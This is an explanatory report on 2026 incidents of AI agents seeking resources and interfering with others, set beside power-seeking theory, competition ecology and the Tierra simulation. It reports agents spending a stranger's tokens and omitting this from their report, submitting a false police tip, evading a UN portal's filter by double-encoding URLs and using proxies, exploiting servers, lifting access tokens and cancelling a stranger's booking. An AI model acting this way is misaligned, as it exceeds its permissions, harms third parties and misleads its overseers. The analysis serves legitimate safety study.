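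Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* reports that the model first tried and failed to get free test tokens. It then checked 362 addresses whose secret keys could be worked out from publicly known information, found one with enough tokens, and paid from that. Its reasoning touched on whether this was ethical but almost immediately concluded that the tokens were "effectively abandoned" and worth nothing. It reported the work as done but didn't mention where the tokens came from. OpenAI discovered the episode three months later, on 25 September, after expanding its monitoring, and has since added restrictions on internet access.

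The tokens' market price of zero doesn't show that their owner had no use for them. The model had just tried and failed to get tokens for free, so it had evidence that they were scarce for a developer who needed some. Its judgement does have some support, because anyone who leaves tokens in an account with public keys can expect to lose them, and nobody has identified an owner who was relying on these.

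According to Protos, OpenAI's more general objection is that a model can decide for itself that nobody is likely to be hurt and go ahead without the owner's consent. On the main Ethereum network, the same behaviour would have cost somebody real money. But the model might not have behaved the same way there, because one of its reasons for going ahead was that the tokens were worthless.

Engadget describes the model as hiding what it did, while Tom's Hardware suggests it may have seen no need to explain something it had already justified. The reasoning quoted in the press contains no plan to conceal anything. Either account could explain the omission, which misleads the user whether or not it was deliberate.

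The payment was clearly a means to an end. If OpenAI had supplied a wallet with tokens in it, the model would have had no reason to look for someone else's. There is no sign that the account holder's loss was itself a goal.

### Why different goals might lead to the same resources

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps the agent reach another goal. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to acquire resources whatever their designers built them for, unless the designers take care to prevent it. His example is a chess-playing robot. It has no goal of acquiring money or computers for their own sake, but more computing power would help it play better.

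In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued more generally that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources and staying in existence. These goals would improve an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) brought up this idea of convergent goals in its coverage of ROME.

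Turner, whose impact penalty appeared in the previous section, later worked with other colleagues on a mathematical version of the claim in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible. The paper defines the power of a state as, roughly, the best reward an agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. An agent in a powerful state could therefore do well at many different goals.

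Suppose an agent has to choose whether to get some tokens. Without them, it can only stop. With them, it can finish by running program A, B or C. Each of these four outcomes is final, and a goal assigns a reward to each.

The rewards 10, 7, 3 and 1 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, each of which is a different goal. The 10 falls on "stop" in 6 of them and on one of the three programs in the other 18, so getting the tokens is optimal for three-quarters of the goals. The fraction is the same for any four rewards, as long as one is the highest.

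In the same example, if each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a single outcome is worth 1/2 on average and the best of three is worth 3/4. The agent therefore has more power with the tokens than without them.

The theorem extends this kind of counting to larger worlds when the options that one action opens contain a copy of the options that the other action opens, meaning that relabelling the states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger one. Shufflings of the reward that favour the larger set are then at least as common as those that favour the smaller one. The theorem also assumes a finite number of states, an agent that can see which state it is in, rewards that depend only on the state, and an optimal policy.

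An action that gives the agent more power is not always the better choice. In a modified version of the example, the agent can run A or B immediately and needs tokens only for C. Getting the tokens takes one extra step, after which it can run any of the three. The tokens raise the average value of its best option from 2/3, with two options, to 3/4, with three. But getting them is worth the delay only when C is the favourite, which happens in at most a third of the shufflings.

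*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* proves this point with an example that uses the same two values, 3/4 and 2/3. In the changed example the theorem's condition fails. An agent that goes for the tokens gives up the chance to run A or B immediately, and the token route doesn't offer a copy of that chance because everything on it arrives a step later.

### Trained systems and random goals

The main objection to applying the theorem is that nobody trains AI systems by picking a goal at random and computing the optimal policy for it. ROME completed under a quarter of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, so it was far from optimal at the kind of work it was trained for. Its developers also chose its tasks and training data carefully rather than at random.

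Turner and others have tried to drop the assumption that agents are optimal. Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a theorem about agents that come within a fixed margin of the best possible result. If the margin in the first token example is 0.1, an agent with tokens gets at least 0.65 on average and an agent without them gets at most 0.5, so the agent is still better off with tokens. The theorem is useful only if trained models come close to the best result, which it cannot show.

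In another 2022 paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli dropped the requirement of near-optimality. They argued that a decision procedure only needs to be retargetable, which means, roughly, that changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. A great many systems meet this condition, which may be a reason to be cautious about what the result means. In the token example, an agent could have no drive to acquire anything, pick one of the four final outcomes at random, and still get the tokens three times out of four, because three of the outcomes include them.

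The assumption about random goals is harder to remove. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramár (2023) considered only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. They showed, under some simplifying assumptions, that an agent with such a goal will probably avoid being shut down when given the choice in a new situation. This models training better than shuffling every possible goal does. But many goals fit the same training rewards, and the result depends on how likely the agent is to learn each of them. A model trained on human writing has presumably picked up some of its norms about other people's property, and nobody knows how to quantify that influence.

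The count also depends on how we describe the world. If the agent can stop and write any of three different messages to its user, then "stop" covers three outcomes. Each side now has three outcomes, and the tokens have no advantage. One can correctly reply that hardly anyone gives an agent a goal that depends on the exact wording of a message, whereas plenty of people want programs to run. But that is an assumption about which goals are likely, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to hold without one.

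The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a more limited conclusion than Bostrom in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He considered an ideally rational agent with randomly selected desires and asked which choices it would be more likely to make. He found a bias towards choices that leave more options open later, but no general bias towards acquiring resources.

Finally, the theorem does not distinguish taking tokens from asking for them. An agent that asks its user for tokens ends up with the same programs available as one that spends a stranger's tokens. At most, it leads us to expect that the agent will want tokens. How the agent gets them depends on its training, its instructions and whether the software around it lets it ask.

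### Do the two incidents fit?

The wallet incident fits Omohundro's basic reasoning well, though it may have surprised OpenAI's engineers. The model needed tokens for its task, failed to get them by permitted means, and took them from elsewhere.

However, it is weak evidence for the broader claim that many different goals lead agents to seek the same resources. The model had one goal, which happened to require a fee, and using tokens to pay a fee doesn't show a general drive to collect them. The published accounts don't mention the model gathering more tokens than the job needed, although they omit the amount it spent.

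To test the broader claim, researchers could give agents many kinds of task, only some of which need tokens, and leave the same unguarded account within reach each time. If the agents took tokens only when they were short of them, ordinary reasoning about how to finish the task would explain the behaviour. If they also took tokens for tasks that did not need them, such as correcting the spelling in a document, that would look much more like the general tendency that Omohundro and Bostrom describe.

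On the team's description, the mining resembles this last kind of case, since the task didn't need it. Some people found it so alarming for that reason, which is also why the argument explains it badly. The argument concerns things that help an agent reach its goal, and nobody has said how the coins would have helped. Coins give an agent more options only if it can spend them, and the team does not report that this one could, or that it tried. If it could not, the mining was at best wasted effort, and an optimal policy for the task would have left it out.

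A defender of the argument could reply that the agent learned a general habit of gathering resources from other tasks, where doing so earned extra reward, and then applied it where it was no use. Trained systems do carry habits over in this way, but the team describes no earlier tasks that rewarded gathering extra resources. Until someone does, the behaviour could also be explained by an accidental habit, imitation of mining scripts in the training data or a malicious download, none of which requires the agent to want resources.

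### Is this parasitism?

The ROME case closely resembles cryptojacking, in which criminals secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Trend Micro's *Alibaba OSS Buckets Compromised to Distribute Malicious Shell Scripts via Steganography* names TeamTNT and Kinsing among the groups that compete to do this, and forecasts that criminals will target more cloud services. Such groups had already misused Alibaba's cloud storage, which makes the theory that an outside attacker was on ROME's servers a little less far-fetched, but it is not evidence about this incident.

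| Case | Host | What the host loses | Who gains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptojacking | The computer's owner | Processing power and electricity | The criminals, in coins | Until someone removes the program |
| ROME | The training team | Processor time and money | Unknown | It came back over several runs |
| Test tokens | An unidentified account holder | An undisclosed number of tokens | Whoever wanted the job done | One job |

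Cryptojacking fits the biological definition of parasitism fairly well if we count the gain in money rather than offspring. In the ROME case, a host was harmed, and the mining went on long enough to count as a lasting relation. But it is unclear who gained, and the answer differs with each explanation of the incident.

If the agent had installed malicious software, the attacker gained, and this was ordinary cryptojacking. The agent's role would be closer to that of a mosquito that carries malaria from one person to another. If mining had somehow raised the reward, the behaviour itself would have benefited, because training would make it more common in later versions of the model. If the coins went to an account that nobody could use, the team lost and nobody gained, which biologists would call amensalism.

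It would be odd to call the agent itself the parasite, because it had no recorded use for the coins and the processors it diverted were assigned to training. If the agent was ROME, the mining slowed the training that was improving it.

We know that OpenAI gained in the wallet case, because the model finished the job OpenAI had set. But a single payment is not a lasting relationship. A closer term from biology is kleptoparasitism, in which an animal steals food that another has collected, as when a gull snatches a fish from a puffin. The term fits, but it explains nothing about the model's behaviour beyond what the missing tokens and the lack of permission already explain. The comparison is also inexact, because a gull eats the fish it steals, while the model had no use for the tokens beyond paying the fee.

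## Agents on live websites: a false police tip, a UN data portal and a gym waiting list

The model that spent a stranger's test tokens had a specialised job, but most web agents fill in forms, look up figures and make bookings. This routine work also went wrong in 2026. One agent sent the police an invented tip about a homicide, a group of agents sent thousands of requests to a United Nations data portal, and another agent reportedly cancelled a stranger's gym booking to help its user get a place. The evidence varies in quality. Anthropic published its own account of the tip, an outside researcher reconstructed the requests, and the gym story is second-hand.

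### The police tip

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing whether its model Claude Haiku 4.5 could make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that asks the public about unsolved murders, and it had a tip form. The model wrote that it might have information and added, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". It named a street mentioned on the page and submitted the form. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page had not described a suspect.

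The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's report of 9 October 2026 on the model's instructions. The instructions banned purchases, logins, new accounts and giving out personal data. They also told the model not to "submit anything destructive", but they did not rule out submitting forms. The model left the optional name and contact boxes blank, which is consistent with the ban on personal data.

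The list's item on destructive submissions arguably did cover the tip, since false information about a homicide can waste detectives' time or point them towards an innocent person. But while an agent can tell from the page that it is logging in or buying something, it can only recognise a destructive submission by thinking about what happens after it clicks the button.

The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. The police did not explain why, so it is unclear whether they would catch a similar tip again. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to the police, though PhillyVoice gives the date as 8 October. Anthropic says the incidents in its report had minimal real-world impact, while the police called the delay unacceptable. Both can be right, because the tip did little damage but went unnoticed for more than two months,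 so nobody could have limited the damage if it had been worse.

Based on the test record, Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone, though it says this view may change as it analyses the incident further. The test for intention from Ward and colleagues supports this interpretation. If the police had been certain to receive the same false tip from someone else, the model would still have had its example task to complete, which included submitting the form, so misinforming the police was a side effect.

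### Sixteen thousand requests to a UN portal

UNCTADstat is a public statistics site run by the UN's trade and development body. Rowan Howard-Jones, an independent researcher, used data from the lab Transluce to trace more than 16,000 requests that AI agents made to the site between 13 April and 19 June 2026. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*, he considers it "highly likely" that OpenAI operated the agents. His evidence includes request labels such as CHATGPTTEST1, and a link to a public wiki that people had already connected with OpenAI's agents. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but says it is reviewing the findings and has offered the UN a briefing.

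The agents looked for figures on subjects such as food trade and industry. Fakti's *OpenAI AI agents bombarded UN website with 16,000 queries* reports that Howard-Jones could not establish their exact tasks but assumes they had to collect public data or show how well they could find it.

A filter blocked some ordinary requests. GeekWeek, a Polish technology site, reports that the agents then changed their requests instead of stopping, and gradually got more data out of each scan. They also behaved as though their access key was wrong and tried other names. One way they got past the restriction was by encoding a word in the web address twice. They also used Urlquery, a service that opens web pages in an isolated browser, to send requests they apparently couldn't send themselves. Some requests went through practice pages that Google had deliberately built with security flaws for teaching.

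GeekWeek found no sign that anyone had told the agents to attack the site. It reports that Alex Stamos, a security expert who teaches at Stanford, thought the behaviour bordered on hacking but was mainly very aggressive data collection. The information was public, and there is no confirmation that the agents stole data or broke into UN systems.

The 16,000 requests over 68 days average about 235 a day, or one every six minutes. That load should barely affect a public website unless most of the requests arrived in short bursts, and these accounts include no report of the portal slowing down. The clearer problem is that the agents kept looking for ways around a restriction after they had encountered it.

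Fakti quotes OpenAI as saying it is extending its investigation of misbehaving models to lower-risk cases, including "excessive numbers of queries to sites". According to GeekWeek, OpenAI also accepts that some of the behaviour under review may have disrupted outside services.

### The gym booking

Anadolu reports that an Australian man used an AI agent to get a place in a popular Pilates class. The agent reportedly hacked the gym's booking system, booked further ahead than the rules allowed, and cancelled another customer's reservation to move the man up the waiting list. Anadolu does not name the man, the gym or the agent. The man's instructions would matter a great deal, because "get me in whatever it takes" permits more than "see if you can get me in".

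The agent cancelled the reservation to get a place, and would have had no reason to touch anyone else's booking if one had been free. Bruce Schneier, a security expert interviewed by Anadolu, compares such agents to a genie that grants a wish in a way the person did not want, and says that they "are not trying to be malicious". That is plausible, but nobody can check it without the agent's records.

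In Xie and colleagues' *ClashBench* tests, an agent cancelled a team's regular meeting to book its room. This makes the gym story easier to believe, but doesn't show that it happened as Anadolu describes.

### Why training rewards persistence

Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its October report "persistence". The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) quotes the company's definition, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given.

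In one case, Claude Mythos Preview was using a university's public analysis tool when the tool returned an error. The model found a script on the university's server that would send back any requested file, and used the script to read its own code. The code had a flaw that let the model run commands on the server, so it finished its calculations there. This would be good work from a programmer fixing their own tool, but the university had not invited Claude to repair or control its server.

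In another case, Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to every visitor's browser. It used them to get data that the government normally charges for.

Training could produce this habit. Suppose a model practises on 100 tasks and earns 1 point for each one it completes. It can complete 80 as instructed. A restriction blocks the other 20, but a workaround succeeds half the time. A model that stops at every restriction earns 80 points, and one that tries the workaround earns about 90. If the scoring program never checks how the model completed a task, training will favour the workaround.

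The developer could give points for stopping and explaining the problem. The workaround earns 0.5 points on average for each blocked task, so stopping has to earn more than that, perhaps 0.6. But if a task is merely difficult and an honest attempt succeeds 40 percent of the time, the model will earn more by giving up. The developer therefore has to reward stopping at a restriction but not at an ordinary difficulty, even though an error message from a university's server could indicate either.

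Persistence is harder to remove than a plain bug because people want an agent to try a second search when the first finds nothing, and to fix its code when the code fails. Anthropic says it is changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely, which suggests it sees training as at least part of the cause. Stronger evidence would come from training two copies of a model, one rewarded for stopping at restrictions and one not, and comparing what they do on the same websites.

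An agent may persist even when it suspects that it could hurt someone. Earlier in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite clear evidence that they were real. Anthropic then edited the record of the run to make this evidence clearer and tested the model again. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic says that its models never deviated from trying to solve the exercises and that in some cases they tried to stop. There is therefore no sign that the models wanted to do damage, but a mistaken belief that they were in a simulation doesn't fully explain their actions.

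One failure in Anthropic's October report looks like an ordinary mistake about how a website works, rather than a result of persistence. In a separate test, Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before submitting a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page.

The police tip doesn't fit the definition of persistence either, because the model had no obstacle to work around. The model's incomplete instructions are a better explanation.

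### Why a list of forbidden acts is never complete

The law professor Anat Lior argues in PhillyVoice that a human worker told not to log in or buy anything would still know not to send the police an invented witness account. She writes that the model treated anything not on the list of forbidden acts as acceptable.

A longer list would have helped with this form, but the model was working on randomly selected pages, so the people writing the instructions could not know which forms it would find. A ban on all submissions would have prevented the tip, but it would also have stopped the model from practising harmless ones, such as submitting a search form. Banning only destructive submissions allowed that practice but left the model to judge which submissions were harmful.

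Lior attributes the failure to a lack of common sense. That explanation may be too broad, because a model can have learned a rule and still fail to apply it, as o3 did in one of METR's tests. Haiku 4.5 might well have answered correctly if asked whether sending false tips to the police is acceptable, but nothing raised that question during the test.

Instructions and training also interact. In Qu and colleagues' paired scenarios, Claude Code overstepped only after the researchers deleted the statement of what it was allowed to touch. An agent trained to finish its tasks will tend to use whatever freedom its instructions leave. Lior would tell agents what they may do instead of only what they may not do, though this safeguard has its own drawbacks.

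She worries more about scale. If agents carried out a million tasks a day and made a certain mistake once in 10,000 tasks, they would make it 100 times a day. These figures are invented, but they show why one filtered tip matters beyond its own effects. A police force can ignore one false report much more easily than it can sort through a hundred.

### Exploitation and interference

Ecologists divide competition into two kinds. In exploitation competition, each party takes from a shared supply and leaves less for the other, as when ants and mice eat the same seeds. In interference competition, one party directly keeps the other away from the supply, as when one species of barnacle grows over a smaller species or levers it off the rock.

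| Incident | Who loses | Who gains | Closest relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police tip | The police, and possibly the victim's family or an innocent person | Nobody | Amensalism |
| UN portal | Other users, if capacity runs short | Whoever wanted the data | Exploitation competition, if capacity runs short |
| Gym booking | The customer whose reservation the agent cancelled | The agent's user | Interference competition |

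Anthropic got a record of a completed practice task, but it did not benefit from the police receiving a false tip. A copy of the form would have worked just as well for the practice.

The requests to the UN portal are exploitation at most, because the agents used a shared server without blocking anyone else from it. To show that they were competing with other users, we would need evidence that the server was short of capacity, and an average of one request every six minutes is not evidence of that.

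The gym incident involved both kinds of competition. The agent booked too early, taking a place from the shared supply before others could, and it removed a rival by cancelling the other customer's reservation. But the rivalry was between the two customers. The agent had no use for a Pilates class, so it was acting more like an aggressive assistant than a competing animal.

This classification helps predict when agents will interfere with other users. Neither kind of competition should appear when there is plenty for everyone, and the agent would probably have left the other customer alone if the class had been half empty. Animals also use energy and risk injury when they interfere with each other, which discourages them from fighting over everything, but an agent that has already got into a booking system can cancel a reservation with a single command. We should therefore expect the most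 interference where supplies are scarce and the software lets one user's agent change another user's bookings.

### The Lotka-Volterra competition model

The standard mathematical model of competition comes from Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who developed it in the 1920s and 1930s. Two species have populations N₁ and N₂, which change at these rates:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂)

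Here r₁ is how fast species 1 grows per member when there is no crowding. K₁ is its carrying capacity, the population at which it would settle if it were alone. The number α₁₂ (alpha) measures how much one member of species 2 slows the growth of species 1, compared with one extra member of species 1. If α₁₂ is 2, each member of species 2 slows that growth as much as two extra members of species 1 would. The second equation uses the same quantities with the species swapped.

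To find out whether both species can survive, suppose that species 2 is alone and has settled at K₂. A few members of species 1 then arrive. Because N₁ is close to zero, species 1 grows at this rate per member:

r₁ × (1 − α₁₂K₂/K₁)

This is positive only if α₁₂ is less than K₁/K₂. The same argument applies when species 2 is the newcomer. Stable coexistence therefore requires both conditions:

α₁₂ < K₁/K₂ and α₂₁ < K₂/K₁

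When these hold, each species can recover after becoming rare, so neither can drive the other out.

For example, suppose both carrying capacities are 100, so both alphas must be below 1 for the species to coexist. If both are 0.5, the two species settle at about 67 each, because 67 + 0.5 × 67 is about 100. Each population is smaller than it would be alone, but both survive. If both alphas are 1.5 and the species grow equally fast, the one that starts with more members drives the other out. Roughly, two similar species coexist when each limits its own growth more than its rival's, perhaps because they eat partly different foods.

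### People and agents on one server

Suppose a website's server can answer 100 requests a second. People send 60 and agents send 90, so the total is 150. If the server shares its capacity in proportion to demand, it answers two-thirds of each group's requests, so people get 40 answers a second instead of the 60 they would get without the agents.

The agents lose too, because they get 60 answers when they would have got all 90 if nobody else had been using the server. This is resource competition in the strict sense. If the agents had sent only 40 requests, the server could have answered everyone and there would have been no competition.

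The shortage gets worse if the agents respond to failed requests by sending many more. For example, they might reach 180 requests a second while people keep sending requests at the same rate as before.

| Agents send | People send | People get | Agents get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 90 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 180 | 60 | 25 | 75 |

Each extra answer the agents get by sending more requests is one that people lose, even though the agents have not attacked anyone. If people also refreshed the page and doubled their requests to 120, the shares would go back to 40 and 60, with everyone sending twice as many requests for the same result. A real server might do worse, because overload can make it slow down for everybody or stop answering at all.

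The Lotka-Volterra equations are poorly suited to asking whether people and agents can coexist, because they assume that a population grows when it gets enough of the resource and shrinks when it doesn't. Whether a request succeeds or fails doesn't directly change the number of agents, which depends on how many tasks people and companies start and how much computing power they pay for.

A better comparison is cattle sharing a pasture with wild deer. If the grass runs short, hunger reduces the number of deer. But the farmer can buy hay and keep the whole herd, so the cattle go on eating the grass at a rate that depends little on how much is left.

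We could adapt the model by dropping the second equation and holding N₂ fixed. Species 1 then settles at K₁ − α₁₂N₂, or disappears if that value is zero or negative. We can't use the coexistence condition to predict whether species 2 survives, because this version assumes that it does. Even this version fits website visitors only loosely, since people who see an error page leave for many reasons and can come back the next day.

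Companies do react eventually. They may send their agents elsewhere if a website becomes too slow to be useful, and they may send fewer if it charges them. These responses depend on what the companies notice and pay for, which Lotka and Volterra's equations don't include. The server example didn't need those equations either, since it took only division.

### How much load AI crawlers cause

The best measurements of machine traffic are of crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk, often to collect training data for AI models. Most are simpler than the agents on the UN portal and may only follow links, but they use the same servers.

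In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025), the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth it used for multimedia downloads had grown by 50 percent since January 2024. It attributed the growth largely to programs collecting its openly licensed images for AI models. Bots accounted for about 35 percent of page views but at least 65 percent of the traffic that cost the most to serve.

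Together, these shares imply that a bot's page view caused roughly three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's. That is similar to an alpha of 3.5, although the figures cover all bots, including search engines. Wikimedia says this is because people tend to read popular pages, which it keeps in temporary stores close to readers, while crawlers also fetch obscure pages, which have to come from its main data centres.

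Crawlers and people often want different pages, which protects readers to some extent. But crawler traffic leaves less spare capacity for a surge. After the former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people streamed a long video of one of his debates from Wikimedia's servers. Some of Wikimedia's internet connections filled up, and pages loaded slowly for some users. Crawlers had already raised the level of traffic before this surge of viewers.

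A website can also pay for extra capacity, which raises its bill. Read the Docs hosts documentation for open-source software. In *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024), it described one crawler that downloaded 73 terabytes of files in a month, including almost 10 in a single day, costing the site more than $5,000. After the site blocked AI crawlers, traffic for its downloadable files fell from about 800 gigabytes a day to about 200.

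These costs are a much clearer case of exploitation than the UN portal. The competition model also leaves out the link between visits and server capacity, because its equations treat carrying capacity as a constant. Donations pay for much of Wikimedia's equipment, and people are more likely to donate if they visit. If AI systems answer questions using Wikipedia's text and people visit less often, there may be less money for servers.

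### Experiments with a limited supply

Simulations let researchers control how scarce a resource is and what each agent knows about it. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave five language-model agents a shared lake holding up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents discussed the situation and chose how much to catch, and the remaining fish then doubled, up to the limit of 100. If each agent takes 10 tonnes from a full lake, 50 remain and the lake refills. If each takes 15, only 25 remain and the lake recovers to 50, which is too little for each agent to take 15 again.

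Most models in the study emptied the lake or one of the two similar resources. Even the best kept the resource going in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Newer models may do better. The lake also differs from a server, which has its full capacity again the next second however heavily people used it before. Overfishing destroys future supply, while too many requests mostly harm whoever is using the server at the time.

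Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, built a world closer to the Lotka-Volterra model. Their agents used energy, died when it ran out, and could reproduce, so population size did depend on the resource. They could also share energy with other agents or attack them for it. When energy was very scarce, attack rates in the strongest models passed 80 percent. But the researchers had listed attacking as a possible action, and the models may have treated the simulation as a survival game like those in their training data.

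Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tested 13 models in 400 simulated cases. A quarter of the cases concerned an even more deliberate conflict, "malicious competition", in which an agent undermines other agents to gain an advantage. They built each scenario around a harmful motive, the abilities needed to act on it and an attempt to avoid monitoring. A case counted as a failure only if the agent achieved the risky objective and a separate model, GPT-4.1, did not catch it.

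Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether cheaper tests could predict these failures. They scored each model on motive, capability and ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three scores, so a low score on any one keeps the combined score low. For example, scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.08. Across the 13 models, the combined score had a correlation of 0.84 with the average failure rate, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Capability alone did not explain the differences in failure rate, since Gemini 3 Pro failed more often than the similarly capable GPT-5.2.

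These results help to compare models in situations designed to bring out the behaviour, but they don't measure how often an agent with an ordinary booking task would sabotage another agent. *ClashBench* comes closer because its agents had routine tasks. Xie and colleagues also chose its conflicts deliberately, so their results don't measure how often agents interfere in everyday use, but the agents did interfere without being given a harmful motive.

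## Parasites in the Tierra simulation, and the argument that selection will shape AI

The agents in *ClashBench* interfered with other tasks because they had their own tasks to finish. Around 1990, the biologist Thomas Ray built a simulation called Tierra, in which programs copied themselves with occasional errors. The programs came to exploit each other without any task, reward or instructions. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition between developers will shape AI systems in a similar way. His critics reply that people choose which AI systems to copy, much as breeders choose which dogs to breed.

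### How Tierra works

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes a simulated computer whose memory holds about 60,000 instructions. He simulated the machine partly for safety, because programs that copy themselves and change could be very hard to remove from a real computer, whereas inside the simulation they are just data.

Ray wrote the first program himself. It was 80 instructions long and did nothing except copy itself. It found its own beginning and end, worked out its length, reserved that much memory and copied itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then got its own simulated processor and did the same.

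The programs compete for processor time and memory. The simulator gives each program a short turn to run. Once programs fill about 80 percent of the memory, a routine called the reaper starts removing them. It tends to remove the oldest first, but programs that cause errors move up the queue.

Ray also made the copying unreliable. The simulator flips one bit (a single 0 or 1) for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy, so roughly one in 12 to 31 copies of the first program contains an error. It also flips bits elsewhere in memory, at a lower rate.

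A program in Tierra can run the code in another program's memory but cannot write there. To jump, a program searches for a short pattern of marker instructions instead of using a numbered address. It then runs whatever follows the nearest match, even if that code belongs to a neighbour.

### How the parasites appeared

The first program marks the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110, so a single flipped bit can turn the first marker into the second. A program with this error measures its length only up to the start of its copying routine, which is 45 instructions, so its offspring are made without the routine.

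A 45-instruction program cannot reproduce alone. But its search for a copying routine usually covers 200 to 400 instructions, and if a complete program is within that distance, the short one uses its neighbour's routine to copy itself. Parasites like this typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. The laptop Ray used for most of the development ran about 12 million instructions an hour.

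Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, reports that the following arms race took place over about a billion instructions.

| Length | What the program did |
|---|---|
| 80 | Copied itself (Ray's original) |
| 45 | Used a neighbour's copying routine |
| 79 | Resisted the 45-instruction parasite |
| 51 | Reproduced in spite of this resistance |
| 80, with 19 instructions changed | Took over the processors of parasites that ran its code |
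| 61 | Reproduced only next to similar programs |
| 27 | Sat between such neighbours and took over their processors |

Ray tested the resistance by placing a 45-instruction parasite between two 79-instruction programs. The parasite reproduced a little and then died out, whereas it survived indefinitely alongside the original program. He also tried 15 parasites of 51 instructions each against the resistant programs, and only one lasted.

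Ray calls the altered 80-instruction program a hyper-parasite. When a parasite runs the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine sends the parasite's processor into the hyper-parasite's reproduction loop without returning control. It also replaces the parasite's record of its location and length with the hyper-parasite's, so the parasite's processor then makes copies of the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives, in which programs that depended on similar neighbours could spread.

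Ray told Messenger, a University of Delaware publication, that he had no idea all these types would appear. The shortest program to emerge had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than his original.

### Whether they were really parasites

A parasite, by definition, harms its host. Ray notes that the 45-instruction program does its host no direct harm, because it uses its own processor time to run the borrowed code. The host loses only because the shorter program is better at competing for resources, so the borrowing itself is closer to commensalism. The hyper-parasite fits the definition better, since it takes processor time that the other program would have used to produce its own offspring.

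Ray found that the host and parasite populations rose and fell in cycles like those in Lotka and Volterra's equations for predators and prey. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach. Their failed searches generated errors, which moved them up the reaper's queue, and they died. The hosts then recovered, and so did the parasites.

Ecologists knew that a predator or parasite can keep a community diverse by holding back the species that would otherwise take over. Ray ran host programs of 20 different lengths together, and after 30 million instructions only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 lengths, including the parasite's, remained after 35 million instructions.

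The parasites' success also depended on Ray's settings, although he did not choose the parasites themselves. Small parasites flourished when the simulator gave every program the same amount of processor time, because short programs need less time to copy. In long runs where being short gave no such advantage, programs of about 400 to 800 instructions eventually dominated.

### The three conditions for natural selection

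No program in Tierra wanted to exploit another. Natural selection produced the parasites, and in 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that are enough for it to occur:

- **Variation:** individuals differ from each other.
- **Differential reproduction:** some kinds of individual leave more offspring than others.
- **Inheritance:** offspring tend to resemble their parents in the traits that make this difference.

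For example, suppose 1 percent of a population has a trait that lets it leave 10 percent more offspring than the rest. If the offspring inherit the trait, the trait's share of the population grows to about 54 percent after 50 generations and 99 percent after 100. If they don't inherit it, and it instead appears at random in 1 percent of each generation, its share stays at 1 percent however useful it is.

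In Tierra, copying errors supplied the variation, offspring inherited their parents' instructions, and some programs reproduced faster than others. But Ray had to write the first self-copying program himself, so Tierra does not show how copying could begin.

### Self-copying programs from random code

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started instead with about 131,000 programs, each made of 64 random characters. In each round they joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program, and split it in two again. The programs could overwrite themselves and each other, but nothing rewarded them for copying. In 40 percent of runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds.

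This did not happen in every programming language. In SUBLEQ, a very simple one, no self-copying program appeared even after billions of executions. When the researchers added one they had written, it often took over. The shortest they could write was 60 characters long, which may be too long to arise by chance.

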